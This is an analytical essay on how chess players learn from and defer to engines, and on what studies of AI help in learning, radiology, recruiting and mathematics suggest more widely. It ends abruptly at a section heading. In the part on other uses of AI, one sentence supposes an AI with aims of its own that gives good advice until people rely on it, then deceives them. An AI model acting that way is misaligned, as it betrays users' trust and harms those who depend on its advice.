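The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had worked on AlphaZero before and co-wrote the paper by McGrath and colleagues, so at least one participant already knew the program well.

The researchers assigned each player three or four concepts, different from the other players', with four puzzles for each concept. The players solved these puzzles, then studied them with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. The researchers randomly chose which puzzles to use before the lesson and which to use after it.

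| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The published table gives the fourth player a gain of 6 points, apparently because it divides the final score by 16 instead of 15.

If the lesson had no effect and each player was equally likely to improve or get worse, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of all four improving. Schut and colleagues report much stronger evidence, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. Players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Even if the changes varied as little as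 these totals allow, the standard error across the 13 concepts would be about 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation, but much less unlikely than the published figure implies.

A larger problem is that every grandmaster had the lesson between the two sets of puzzles, so there was no control group. The lesson may have taught the players what kind of answer to expect. Suppose each of 12 puzzles has four plausible moves, one much more natural than the rest, and AlphaZero's choice is never the natural one. A player who always picks the natural move scores zero. If they notice the pattern and choose at random among the other three, they get about 4 out of 12 without having learned any concept.

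The researchers acknowledge this possibility, which they call priming, but argue that elite players are harder to prime than others because they look for unobvious ideas anyway. The scoring also gave some protection because, according to the preprint, a right move with wrong reasoning counted as wrong. Teaching a player one concept and testing them on another would check for priming directly. The researchers made a similar comparison with their student networks, using training on random positions as the control, but not with the grandmasters.

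### Learning or better prediction

The final puzzles were new and the grandmasters had no help with them, so they were not repeating remembered moves or deferring to the program. But they may still have been imitating AlphaZero by predicting what it would play. A player who has noticed that it readily gives up material and often plays quiet moves will guess more of its choices, even without understanding why they work. Such a player might sacrifice too often in a tournament.

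The researchers could have tested whether players understood the queen sacrifice by showing them the same puzzle with Black's pawn still on h7. A player who understands the idea should refuse to give up the queen there, but one who has only picked up AlphaZero's taste for sacrifices may do it anyway. The researchers could also have asked players to continue from the puzzle positions against an engine, and counted their results instead of how often they agreed with AlphaZero.

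The grandmasters were scored on whether they chose AlphaZero's move, so one who found a different move of equal value got no credit. This adds to the usual problems with measuring players against an engine. The preprint describes a position in which AlphaZero chose to move a pawn to g4, which leads to a draw. A grandmaster called it "practically definitely a wrong move". The puzzles are public, so anyone can check AlphaZero's solutions with a newer engine. But the players' individual answers are private, so outsiders can't tell how many of the answers marked wrong were good moves.

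The players' comments give some evidence of understanding. In another puzzle, AlphaZero moves its queen to d2 as part of a long plan that includes sacrificing a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster explained that the move keeps a knight out of e4, protects a pawn and supports the later sacrifice. AlphaZero's line contained only moves, so the player had to work out the reasons. If examples without explanations were enough for the grandmasters, their ability to find the reasons themselves may be why. Schut and colleagues expect that other players may need a different kind of teaching.

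### Where grandmasters and AlphaZero differ

The researchers suggest that people and AlphaZero approach positions with different expectations. Grandmasters have learned which ideas usually belong in which positions, and look for those. AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily between sides of the board. In one example, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's weakened king, and most players would capture a pawn on h5 to continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and relieves the pressure on Black's king, but according to the paper it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

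They also point to a difference in aims, since people can play to exploit a tired or weaker opponent and AlphaZero doesn't. If this is right, some disagreements between a grandmaster and AlphaZero don't come from gaps in the grandmaster's knowledge. Schut and colleagues offer both explanations as speculation, and the study didn't test either.

### Engine moves in words

Several recent systems give reasons for their moves, which AlphaZero's lines leave out. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes a small language model connected to a Leela network. In each round of training, the model analysed the positions after its most promising moves, combined these analyses into an explanation of why one move was best, and then learned to write that explanation directly. After seven rounds, its estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to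 the median grandmaster's blitz rating on Lichess. The researchers judged the explanations by the strength of the moves, accuracy on puzzles and language models' ratings of the prose. None of these measures shows whether a reader learns anything, and a fluent explanation of a strong move can still give the wrong reason.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* tests the reasons themselves by checking whether they still tell good positions from bad ones in new continuations. Language models did badly on this test. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1 percent when asked directly, because most of its reasons were incidental details such as "Black has a pawn on d6". A method that first collects properties common in winning positions and then selects those that fit the case raised the score to 29.6 percent.

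Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation and preferred the new kind in 59.9 percent of 232 choices. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9, so there could be no real preference. Two players who judged the same pair of explanations agreed only 63 percent of the time. Even a clear preference would be weak evidence of learning, since people can prefer an explanation that doesn't help them.

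*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) comes closest to testing usefulness. Thirty university students each solved 30 puzzles from a children's chess book: ten with no text, ten with the book's solution and ten with a description that OpenAI's o3 model wrote from an engine's analysis. The table gives their average score on a scale of winning chances, where perfect play earns 0.722.

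| Text on screen | Engine's main line only | Worst of three opponent replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Book's solution | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| o3's description | 0.604 | 0.513 |

Both kinds of text helped, but students with a description in front of them achieved only about a quarter to a half of the possible gain. The machine's text helped more than the book's when the opponent followed the engine's main line, and slightly less when the opponent could deviate from it. The book's solutions were shorter and focused on the key idea, which may have made them easier to apply after an unexpected reply.

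Naming the idea without giving the moves may not be enough. When Cui and colleagues gave o3 a list of the concepts in a puzzle, such as a fork, its score hardly changed, going from 0.622 to 0.611. A weaker language model's score rose from 0.195 to 0.320. The researchers didn't try this with the students.

The students could see the text throughout each puzzle and took no later test without it, so their scores measure how well they could follow advice. The twelve-week chess course did test unaided play, but both groups received explanations.

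A test without the text would also reveal errors that don't show up in assisted scores. In its description of one puzzle, o3 tells the student to capture a pawn on d5 with the queen. The capture is correct, but the piece on d5 is a knight. A student who follows the instruction gets full marks and may come away believing that the queen was sacrificed for a pawn.

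## How top players prepare, and who has authority over a move

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles had no opponent to surprise. Normally, they prepare openings at home with an engine and their opponents prepare with the same one, so copying its moves is useful only until the opponent has copied them too.

### From home analysis to the board

A top player usually prepares with a team of other strong players, called seconds. For the 2021 world championship match, Magnus Carlsen's head coach, Peter Heine Nielsen, coordinated four seconds who worked from different parts of Europe, according to ChessBase's *Master Class Vol.8*. Nielsen told ChessBase India that seconds help a great player carry out his own ideas and don't tell him what to do.

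The player's team goes through the openings the opponent is likely to choose. In each critical position, the engine lists several candidate moves with their evaluations, and the team picks one and works out answers to the likely replies. The player memorises these lines and plays from memory until the opponent makes a move the team didn't study. The preparation can cover a whole game. According to Big Think, Ian Nepomniachtchi said after one world championship game that he had studied every move of it beforehand.

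Teams guard their preparation closely. During the 2018 title match, a video showing some of Fabiano Caruana's preparation appeared online and quickly disappeared. According to a post on Lichess, some people found the mistake so hard to believe that they suspected a deliberate trick. Carlsen had released a similar video a week earlier, but blurred it so heavily that viewers couldn't identify some of his team.

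*When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025), a sociological study of professional chess, reports that players often make mistakes soon after the opponent leaves the expected line and their memorised moves run out. It quotes a commentator at the 2024 world championship who called the gap between a player's computer preparation and their own understanding "terrible". Such mistakes are what one would expect if players copy engine moves without understanding them, but Anicker doesn't count the mistakes. Players may also err at that point because the opening has ended and the hardest part of the game has begun.

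### Positions that players can reach but not sustain

Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025), in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, measured what happens to positions around this point. They treated each position as a network of pieces and contested empty squares. Two of these are linked if one piece could capture the other, could recapture on its square, or could take an enemy piece that moved to the empty square. The researchers wrote the links as a matrix A and defined the tension of the position as the largest number λ for which

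A·v = λ·v

has a solution v other than zero. This number shows how quickly the count of possible paths through the network grows as the paths get longer. If every link counts once, two linked pieces have a tension of 1, and so do two separate pairs. Three pieces in a chain have a tension of 1.41, and three that are all linked to one another have a tension of 2. The measure therefore rises when threats depend on each other, and not simply when there are more of them.

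The researchers compared 1,200 grandmaster games with 1,200 tournament games between engines, mainly Stockfish and Leela. In both groups, tension rose until about move 15, stayed high until about move 30 and then fell. It fell faster in the human games. Grandmasters exchanged pieces and resolved threats, while the engines kept more pieces on the board and left threats unresolved.

Cerioli and colleagues also report that grandmasters reached a higher peak than the engines. They suggest that memorised theory, which lasts until about move 20, takes players into positions full of threats, and that players simplify once they have to calculate for themselves. But an appendix to the paper describes the human middlegame peak as distinctly lower than the engines', so the faster fall is the more reliable finding.

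The comparison was also uneven. The human games seem to have been rapid and blitz, whereas the engines had two hours each plus extra time for every move. Slow games between grandmasters had only slightly higher tension, so thinking time probably explains only part of the difference. Organisers of engine tournaments also usually choose the openings and tend to avoid ones that lead to easy draws.

High tension doesn't by itself mean good play. In 300 simulated games of random moves, it was higher than in either group, because random players seldom capture pieces on purpose. Among Lichess players rated from 1000 to 2700, total tension per game rose almost linearly with rating, although longer games also add more to the total. Antipov (2026) repeats the researchers' warning that they haven't shown that engines are stronger because of high tension, in *ИИ удерживает в шахматах больше «стратегического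 напряжения», чем сильнейшие люди*, a news report on the study's publication in APS Open Science.

Still, the faster fall suggests a limit on what players can copy. A grandmaster can memorise an engine's first 20 moves but not the calculation that the next 20 require. If they exchange pieces to make the position manageable, they may lose part of their advantage. The exchange may still be the right decision, because Cerioli and colleagues suggest that simplifying helps people stay accurate. Value-aware advice is meant to avoid the problem by recommending positions the player can handle.

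### Plans that commentators trace to neural networks

Many commentators say that neural-network engines have changed which plans top players choose. The best-known example is advancing the h-pawn, which starts in front of the king's rook. White pushes it as far as the sixth rank, where it takes squares away from Black's king. Doknjas (2022), in *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)*, writes that the idea is old but that the new engines rate it much higher than earlier ones did. Its use against the Grünfeld Defence rose sharply from 2019, when top players were widely using the new engines.

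Doknjas also says these engines are better at evaluating slow, lasting pressure. In a game between Alexander Grischuk and Hikaru Nakamura, older engines rated Black's opening as satisfactory, but newer ones did not. Grischuk, playing White, agreed with the newer engines.

Other claims rest on resemblance or guesswork. Lichess' *Magnus Carlsen plays like AlphaZero* likens Carlsen's 2023 game against Nijat Abasov to the play of AlphaZero and Leela, partly because one of Abasov's pieces became ineffective. But strong players were making enemy pieces ineffective long before neural networks. *The Secrets Of Grandmaster's Moves* says that Jorden van Foreest "probably" got the idea for an attack on Carlsen from an engine's analysis of one of his own earlier games. If so, he had learned from the engine in the strict sense, because he applied its idea in a new position.

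None of these accounts includes a count of how often players chose such plans before and after the new engines appeared. Bilalić and colleagues measured accuracy, which can stay the same while style changes. Researchers could test Doknjas's claim by tracking opening moves that older engines rejected and newer ones recommend. If these moves spread much faster after 2018 than moves that both kinds of engine recommended, changing fashion would be an unlikely explanation.

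### Avoiding the engine's first choice

When all top players have the same engines, a player who follows the main recommendation plays into what the opponent has prepared. The Spectator's chess column points out that players gain no advantage by following 30 moves of shared computer analysis to a lifeless position.

Caruana looks for moves outside the engine's top choices, according to a post on Lichess. Everyone checks what the engine recommends in the critical positions, so a player who has deeply analysed its fifth or sixth choice has a better chance of surprising a strong opponent. At the very least, the opponent will probably have to spend time thinking.

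The grandmaster Jonathan Speelman gives a similar reason in a column for ChessBase. He usually has the engine show three lines. If they are about equally good, he recommends concentrating on the lower-ranked ones, because the opponent's seconds are in a hurry and may have overlooked them. His best example is a rook move by Praggnanandhaa against Nepomniachtchi, which looked natural to a person but which Stockfish didn't rank very highly. A team that relies on the engine's ranking can miss such a move, even though its members would have considered it at the board.

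A small game with invented numbers shows when this helps. White can play the engine's first choice or its fourth, and Black has time to prepare for only one. The table gives White's expected score.

| | Black prepared for the first choice | Black prepared for the fourth choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White plays the first choice | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| White plays the fourth choice | 0.58 | 0.48 |

White's fourth choice scores 0.04 less than the first when Black is equally well prepared for both, a difference of a little over 40 centipawns on the Lichess curve. Catching Black unprepared adds 0.10, so if Black always prepares for the first choice, White gains 0.06 by playing the fourth.

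Now let q be the probability that Black has prepared for the first choice. The fourth choice is better if

0.58q + 0.48(1 − q) > 0.52q + 0.62(1 − q)

or q > 0.7. White can't play the fourth choice every time, because Black would start preparing for it. By choosing each move half the time at random, White scores 0.55 on average whatever Black prepares. Black's best plan is to prepare for the first choice 70 percent of the time. Even between two players who both reason perfectly, White therefore plays the weaker move in half the games.

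Players can surprise their opponents more easily when several moves are almost equally good. If White has five such moves and Black has time to prepare for only two, White can choose at random and surprise Black in three games out of five on average. The same surprise rarely works twice, though, because future opponents can study the game.

Nakamura's solution lasts longer. He likes to start games by moving the pawn in front of his queen's knight one square (1.b3), which gives White no objective advantage. But *Chess Openings In The Engine Era* explains that he has played thousands of games from the resulting positions and knows them better than his opponents do. An opponent can look up the engine's replies in an evening but can't gain that experience so quickly.

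An unusual move is useful only if it leads to a position that is hard to play. According to the Spectator column, anyone can find a new move, but finding one that leads to rich play takes deep expertise. The column adds that if computers could pick out such moves, someone would already have found them. Computers may be starting to gain this ability, since models trained on human games can now estimate which positions people handle badly.

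A player who chooses the engine's fifth-ranked move is still relying on the engine, because the move is on its list and the player uses the engine to check the replies. A measure of how often players choose the engine's top move would count this as a disagreement, so it can fall while players are using engines more.

Anicker thinks deliberate deviations most likely explain why elite players' accuracy fell at the end of the series that Bilalić and colleagues studied. The direct effect of these deviations must be small, because many happen in the first ten moves, which the study doesn't score. A later deviation that gives up 30 centipawns adds only one centipawn to the average loss over 30 scored moves. Deviations could have a larger indirect effect by leaving both players without preparation sooner, in which case opponents' accuracy should have fallen too.

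### Who decides whether a move is good

Anicker mainly asks how engines gained the authority to judge moves. He collected about 271 hours of commentary, or 2.2 million transcribed words, from five world championships and six Candidates tournaments (which determine the challenger) held between 2013 and 2024. He searched the transcripts for terms such as "engine", "computer" and "human", then read the relevant passages closely.

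Commentators often spoke of engines as if they had minds. The verb they used most for an engine or computer was "says" (158 times), and they also used "suggests" (18), "thinks" (17) and "likes" (16). Anicker calls a system that people treat this way a weak agent. A strong agent also has the power to decide what counts as a good move and who counts as a competent player.

He divides the history into four phases. At first, engines were too weak to matter. In the 1980s and 1990s they began to help players with openings and complicated positions. After 1997 they were stronger than people overall, but grandmasters could still improve on the engines' long-term plans, so grandmasters and engines shared authority. That phase ended with neural networks, and now only engines are the authority on what is objectively correct.

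The best evidence for this last change comes from players. A former world title challenger said during the 2024 match that about ten years earlier, with an ordinary laptop and his own knowledge, he wouldn't have feared a supercomputer. He said he now isn't sure he would add anything even to a supercomputer of his own. The German grandmaster Vincent Keymer said in 2023 that human players can no longer correct engines.

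The word counts are weaker evidence, because commentators used the language of minds throughout the period. Anicker also points to qualifications such as "practically speaking" and "from a human point of view", which commentators use to praise moves the engine doesn't rate highly. They used these two phrases 29 times, or about once every nine hours, and he doesn't show that they became more common. Commentators' language may also differ from how players think during a game.

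Anicker concludes that players have given up all authority over the quality of moves. This is convincing if quality means objective quality, but players still judge which sound move will give a particular opponent the most trouble, as Caruana does in his preparation. They also have to judge every position themselves once a game goes beyond their preparation, even if an engine evaluates their decisions afterwards.

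### New roles for players and commentators

Commentary changed faster than play. At the 2013 world championship, the commentators worked without an engine because they wanted to give a human view, but any viewer with a computer could see when they were wrong. The following year's broadcast introduced a compromise that became standard. A bar beside the board shows which side the engine evaluates as better, and by how much, but not which move it recommends.

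When the evaluation bar swings, commentators know that someone has made a mistake or missed a chance, and they have to find the reason. Anicker observes that they usually start from the bar and quickly withdraw an opinion that it contradicts. He therefore regards commentary as the joint work of a person and an engine. The official broadcast of the 2026 world championship adds a move predictor, estimates of winning chances and graphics of how players use their time, according to ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026). Three grandmasters, Peter Svidler, Peter Leko and Maurice Ashley, still provide the commentary.

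Engines also let people who are not especially strong players present elite games, because they can look up the turning points and concentrate on the story. Some professionals now earn more from videos than from tournaments. One participant in the 2024 Candidates said he "would not play" if he couldn't make videos about his games. Organisers have added heart-rate monitors and booths where players can explain their thinking to the audience during a game.

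It is hard to tell how much of this is due to engines. Video platforms and faster games also made chess easier to watch, and Anicker describes all these changes together. The evaluation bar probably helped, since it lets a beginner see at once that a grandmaster has blundered.

### Whether engines enriched the profession

Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, no longer minded that computers did so much of the work. He said that asking him about it was like asking an astronomer whether he minds that a telescope does all the work (quoted in esiegel, 2013, *Weekend Diversion*). Anand also said that people still did some things much better than computers. His comparison was apt then but fits less well now, because an astronomer has to interpret what a telescope shows, while an engine also evaluates positions for the player.

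People who think engines enriched chess point to the new ideas. Doknjas says disagreements between old and new engines led to major advances in all popular openings. A commentator at the 2024 Candidates thanked the "silicon overlords" for showing that moves people used to frown upon can be good. According to Anicker, competing schools of thought once argued over such moves, and engines have made those schools irrelevant.

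Critics object that players now take their ideas from the same source. Vladimir Kramnik has observed that strategies learned from computers dominate human play, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Chess: The Next Move*. Keymer says top players no longer find historical games accurate enough to be relevant to their work. Speelman warns that players can easily be "swept along by the engines" and stop looking at a position as they would during a game.

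These views are compatible, because engines can make more openings playable while leaving players less able to judge without checking whether an opening is sound. The measured evidence on opening variety is mixed, and nobody has measured whether grandmasters' independent judgement has declined. In an old interview translated by Chess in Translation, Carlsen said he had developed essentially without computers. Few of today's young grandmasters could say the same, but they reach the title earlier than his generation did. Growing up with engines has evidently not stopped them from becoming strong.

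Two statements from September 2026 concern AI more widely. Kasparov (2026), in *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI*, jokes that he was the first knowledge worker of the AI era to lose his job to a machine, though he remained world champion for three years after that loss and chess professionals still have work. Polgar and Rubik (2026), in *How can humans prosper in the AI era?*, worry less about jobs than about losing the experience of thinking, failing and discovering. A player who memorises an engine's answer misses some of that experience, whether or not their results suffer.

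Kramnik responded by working with DeepMind to train AlphaZero on variants of chess with changed rules, to find out which ones might work well. Organisers already use Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank so that memorised openings are useless. Comparing the same grandmasters' moves in Fischer Random and ordinary chess would give a rough idea of how much of their accuracy comes from preparation, although the unfamiliar starting positions are also harder to play.

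## Which chess findings hold for other uses of AI

Chess players use AI to prepare for contests in which they have to manage without it, but most people who use AI don't. Chess is unusual in several other ways too, and each of these differences is some reason to expect different results elsewhere.

### How chess differs from other work

The rules of chess never change, so a line that a player memorised last year is usually still sound. The engine also has all the information about the position that the player has. In medicine or hiring, conditions change and people often have information that the AI lacks. Copying the AI should therefore work less well there, and a person's own judgement should add more.

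A chess game has a clear result within hours, and an engine can evaluate every move. A recruiter, however, may never find out how a rejected candidate would have done in the job. When feedback is slow or missing, people will probably learn less from AI and take longer to discover when to trust it.

Chess engines' advice is also almost always right, so ignoring it hurts players much more than following it too readily. If an AI makes more mistakes, following it too readily should do more harm, and ignoring it should do less.

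Stockfish is built only to find good moves, but a company that sells a chatbot may also want people to keep coming back. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers build current systems to satisfy users immediately, with little regard for their long-term abilities. An AI with aims of its own could even give good advice until people relied on it, as one of the liars did in the LessWrong chess game. A good record is therefore weaker evidence of good future advice from these systems than from a chess engine.

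Finally, most serious chess players want to improve, and they have to play tournaments without engines. Employees who always have AI at hand mainly want to finish their work, so they will probably ask for answers more often, practise less and lose more of their unaided skill than chess players do. That loss would also matter less to them, as long as the AI stays available and reliable.

### Unaided skill after AI help

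In the twelve-week chess course, students who could ask for the best move improved less than half as much as students who couldn't. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in three randomised experiments with adults recruited online. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading-comprehension questions, some of them with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the researchers had already given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone.

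| Experiment | Participants analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment has a serious flaw, which the researchers acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with AI could meet this requirement by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 25 percent of the control group and only 3 percent of the AI group. If everyone they excluded had failed the last three problems, both groups would have scored about 55 percent on them.

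For the second experiment, the researchers decided whom to exclude based on a short test that everyone took beforehand without AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 16 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The best evidence that AI made people give up sooner therefore comes from the reading experiment, which was the smallest.

The lower scores could reflect less practice rather than less persistence, since participants without AI had practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems that the others could hand to the AI. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers also change how long people expect a task to take, so working alone starts to feel harder. But these participants had little reason to persist, because their pay didn't depend on their answers. The test also had only three problems, given right after participants lost access to the AI, so it can't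 show whether the effect lasts.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for those who said they had asked for hints or clarification. Some of this difference may come from the kind of people in each group, since those who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89 percent, while the control group, which also had no help, solved 77 percent.

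Two other experiments had the opposite result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. On a five-question test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged about 56 percent. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. These students also broke the rules more often on the first test, but the researchers estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

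Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 students in Berlin study an economics textbook for 25 minutes before a test. One group had an AI tutor throughout, another got it after ten minutes, and a third had only the book. Students with the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the book. Students who had to wait for the tutor did not score significantly higher than the book-only group, although the researchers had expected the delay to help because students would read for themselves first. The difference between the two tutor groups was only marginally significant, but it is some reason to be cautious about making chess students wait for hints. However, a ten-minute wait before any help is very different from a 30-second wait on each problem.

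AI help seems to weaken a skill when it replaces practice of that skill, and it can improve learning when it explains the material or frees time for it, which may be why the results differ. The chess button and the fraction assistant supplied answers to the kind of problem that researchers later tested. In the essay experiment, students with AI spent 12 percent less time writing and 10 percent more time reading and searching, and then took a test on the topic. The Berlin students didn't have the test questions while studying, so they couldn't ask the tutor for the answers.

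Other results fit this account. Contractor and Reyes classed about a third of the students who used AI as having it do the work for them, and these students' essays lost their advantage once the AI was gone. They also cite a study by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with an AI assistant did substantially worse on a later test without it. Fischer and colleagues describe a trial by De Simone and colleagues in which GPT-4 improved learning when it came with teacher guidance and structured prompts.

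Motivation appears to protect learners in the classroom, as it did in chess. The Berlin tutor helped students most when they said they seldom procrastinated. It also helped students more if they started with less knowledge, but in the essay experiment, students with better grades tended to gain more.

### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

Chess players who saw a master's answers kept their own too often, and radiologists made a similar mistake with AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Along with each X-ray, the radiologists saw an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The researchers scored them against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, so "accuracy" here means agreement with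 experts, much as it means agreement with an engine in chess.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, yet showing them its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. They did take the AI's estimates into account, since their own moved 18 percent closer to them. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and fell when it was unsure, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 percent.

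To find out what went wrong, the researchers fitted a model of how people combine two sources of evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The odds are p/(1 − p) for a probability p. The AI evidence is how many times more likely the AI's estimate would be if the disease were present than if it were absent. Someone who combined the two correctly would have b = d = 1, and would count only what the AI adds to what they already know. In the model that best fitted the data, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the correct weight. They also treated it as independent of their own evidence, although both were based on the same X-ray.

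Suppose 15 percent of patients have a disease. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts one patient's chance at 10 percent. The AI puts it at 30 percent because of the same shadow. Taken alone, the AI's estimate multiplies the odds at the 15 percent base rate by (0.30/0.70)/(0.15/0.85), or about 2.4. If the radiologist has already allowed for the shadow, the AI adds no information and the right answer is still 10 percent. With the estimated weights, the radiologist goes up to about 15 percent.

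Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would help with the low weight they give it, but not with the double counting. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually leave each case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. The AI they tested dates from 2019, and a better one would presumably be the right choice for more cases. But radiologists could add much more to the AI's judgements than a chess player can add to an engine's. A calculation that correctly combined their judgements with the AI's was more accurate than 86 percent of the radiologists.

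Fact-checkers also underused AI, but mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, whereas the radiologists judged their own information about right and neglected the AI's. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring says the fact-checkers sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95 percent chance of being true. She suggests training AI to concentrate on information that people aren't already using, which would reduce double counting.

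### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people relax when their AI is good, a better AI could lead to worse decisions. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, starts from a model in which a recruiter checks a candidate carefully only if the AI leaves enough doubt:

C ≤ P ≤ 1 − C

P is the probability that the candidate is good, given the AI's signal, and C is the cost of checking, on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. If C is 0.1, the recruiter checks whenever P is between 10 and 90 percent. A more precise AI puts more candidates outside this range, where the recruiter doesn't check and up to one decision in ten is wrong. This can reduce overall accuracy because the model assumes that a person who checks is always right, which poorly describes a chess player checking an engine.

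Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters. Each assessed 44 job applications for mathematical ability, and Dell'Acqua could check their assessments against the candidates' test results. The recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was.

| AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
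| About 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs spent less time than those with the weaker one, but about as much as those with no AI. So the weaker AI seems to have made people work longer, and there is little sign that the better one made them lazy. The one-point difference in accuracy between recruiters with the better AI and those with the weaker one could easily be due to chance. Those with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale that also counted their confidence, a difference on the border of statistical significance.

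Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85 percent AI would have scored more than ten points higher if they had always followed it. Even recruiters who knew their AI was almost never wrong rejected about 15 percent of its recommendations. The experiment is better evidence that people defer too little than that good AI makes them careless. Collins also doubts that the difference between the two imperfect AIs would replicate, partly because they were described so similarly, one as having performed "very well" and the other "well".

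These recruiters had no private knowledge of the candidates, so following a better AI was the right policy, as it usually is in chess. Recruiters making real hiring decisions might have private knowledge. The experiment also gave them feedback on the first 12 applications, which is more than most recruiters get.

### Variety outside games

The chess evidence that shared advice reduces variety is weak, and the essay experiment doesn't strengthen it. Contractor and Reyes found that the text of students' essays was no more alike when AI was available. But only 31 percent of the students with access asked ChatGPT to draft text. The others mostly used it for explanations or didn't use it, so their wording would be largely their own. All the students also had the same introductory reading on their topic, so their essays may have been fairly similar even without AI.

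The researchers contrast their result with a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that AI made customer-support workers' language more alike. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on creative work by Doshi and Hauser, which reports that AI made individuals more creative but made their collective output less varied. People's work therefore seems more likely to become alike when they adopt the AI's wording or ideas than when they use it to understand something.

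Competition may also make a difference. Elite players sometimes avoid the engine's first choice to surprise an opponent, but a support worker gains nothing by giving a customer an unusual answer. When there is no opponent to exploit predictable choices, a shared source of advice should reduce variety more than it does in elite chess. Sometimes that will be an improvement, because the common answer is the best one.

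### Mathematical results that authors can't explain

AI now solves open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that the people using it could not solve. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading theoretical computer science conference, has changed its rules in response. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI lets authors make progress on important problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. The committee worries about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their talks, and about the number of papers. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, even though it limits each author to five.

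A tournament can ban engines because a game that an engine wins doesn't help compare two people. Banning AI from research in the same way would throw away useful results, since a proof is useful whether a person or an AI finds it. STOC's *Call for Papers* allows authors to use AI if they disclose substantive use, but holds them responsible for what they submit. They must also record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work and how it goes beyond earlier results.

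STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to appear and give the talk, which should show the authors' understanding. Authors may use AI to make the slides and organise the presentation. Reviewers don't have to watch the talk, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

Under this rule, authors must show that they have learned something from the AI and not just deferred to it. It is a weaker test than a chess game, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote, and a recorded talk includes no unexpected questions. A chess player can memorise an opening, but the opponent eventually makes an unexpected move. Authors would find it harder to prepare for a question about what would go wrong if one of the theorem's assumptions were dropped. The rule could still discourage people who don't understand their papers well enough to give a talk. The committee calls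 its policies experiments, and authors won't learn its decisions until February 2027.

### Doing without AI and checking it

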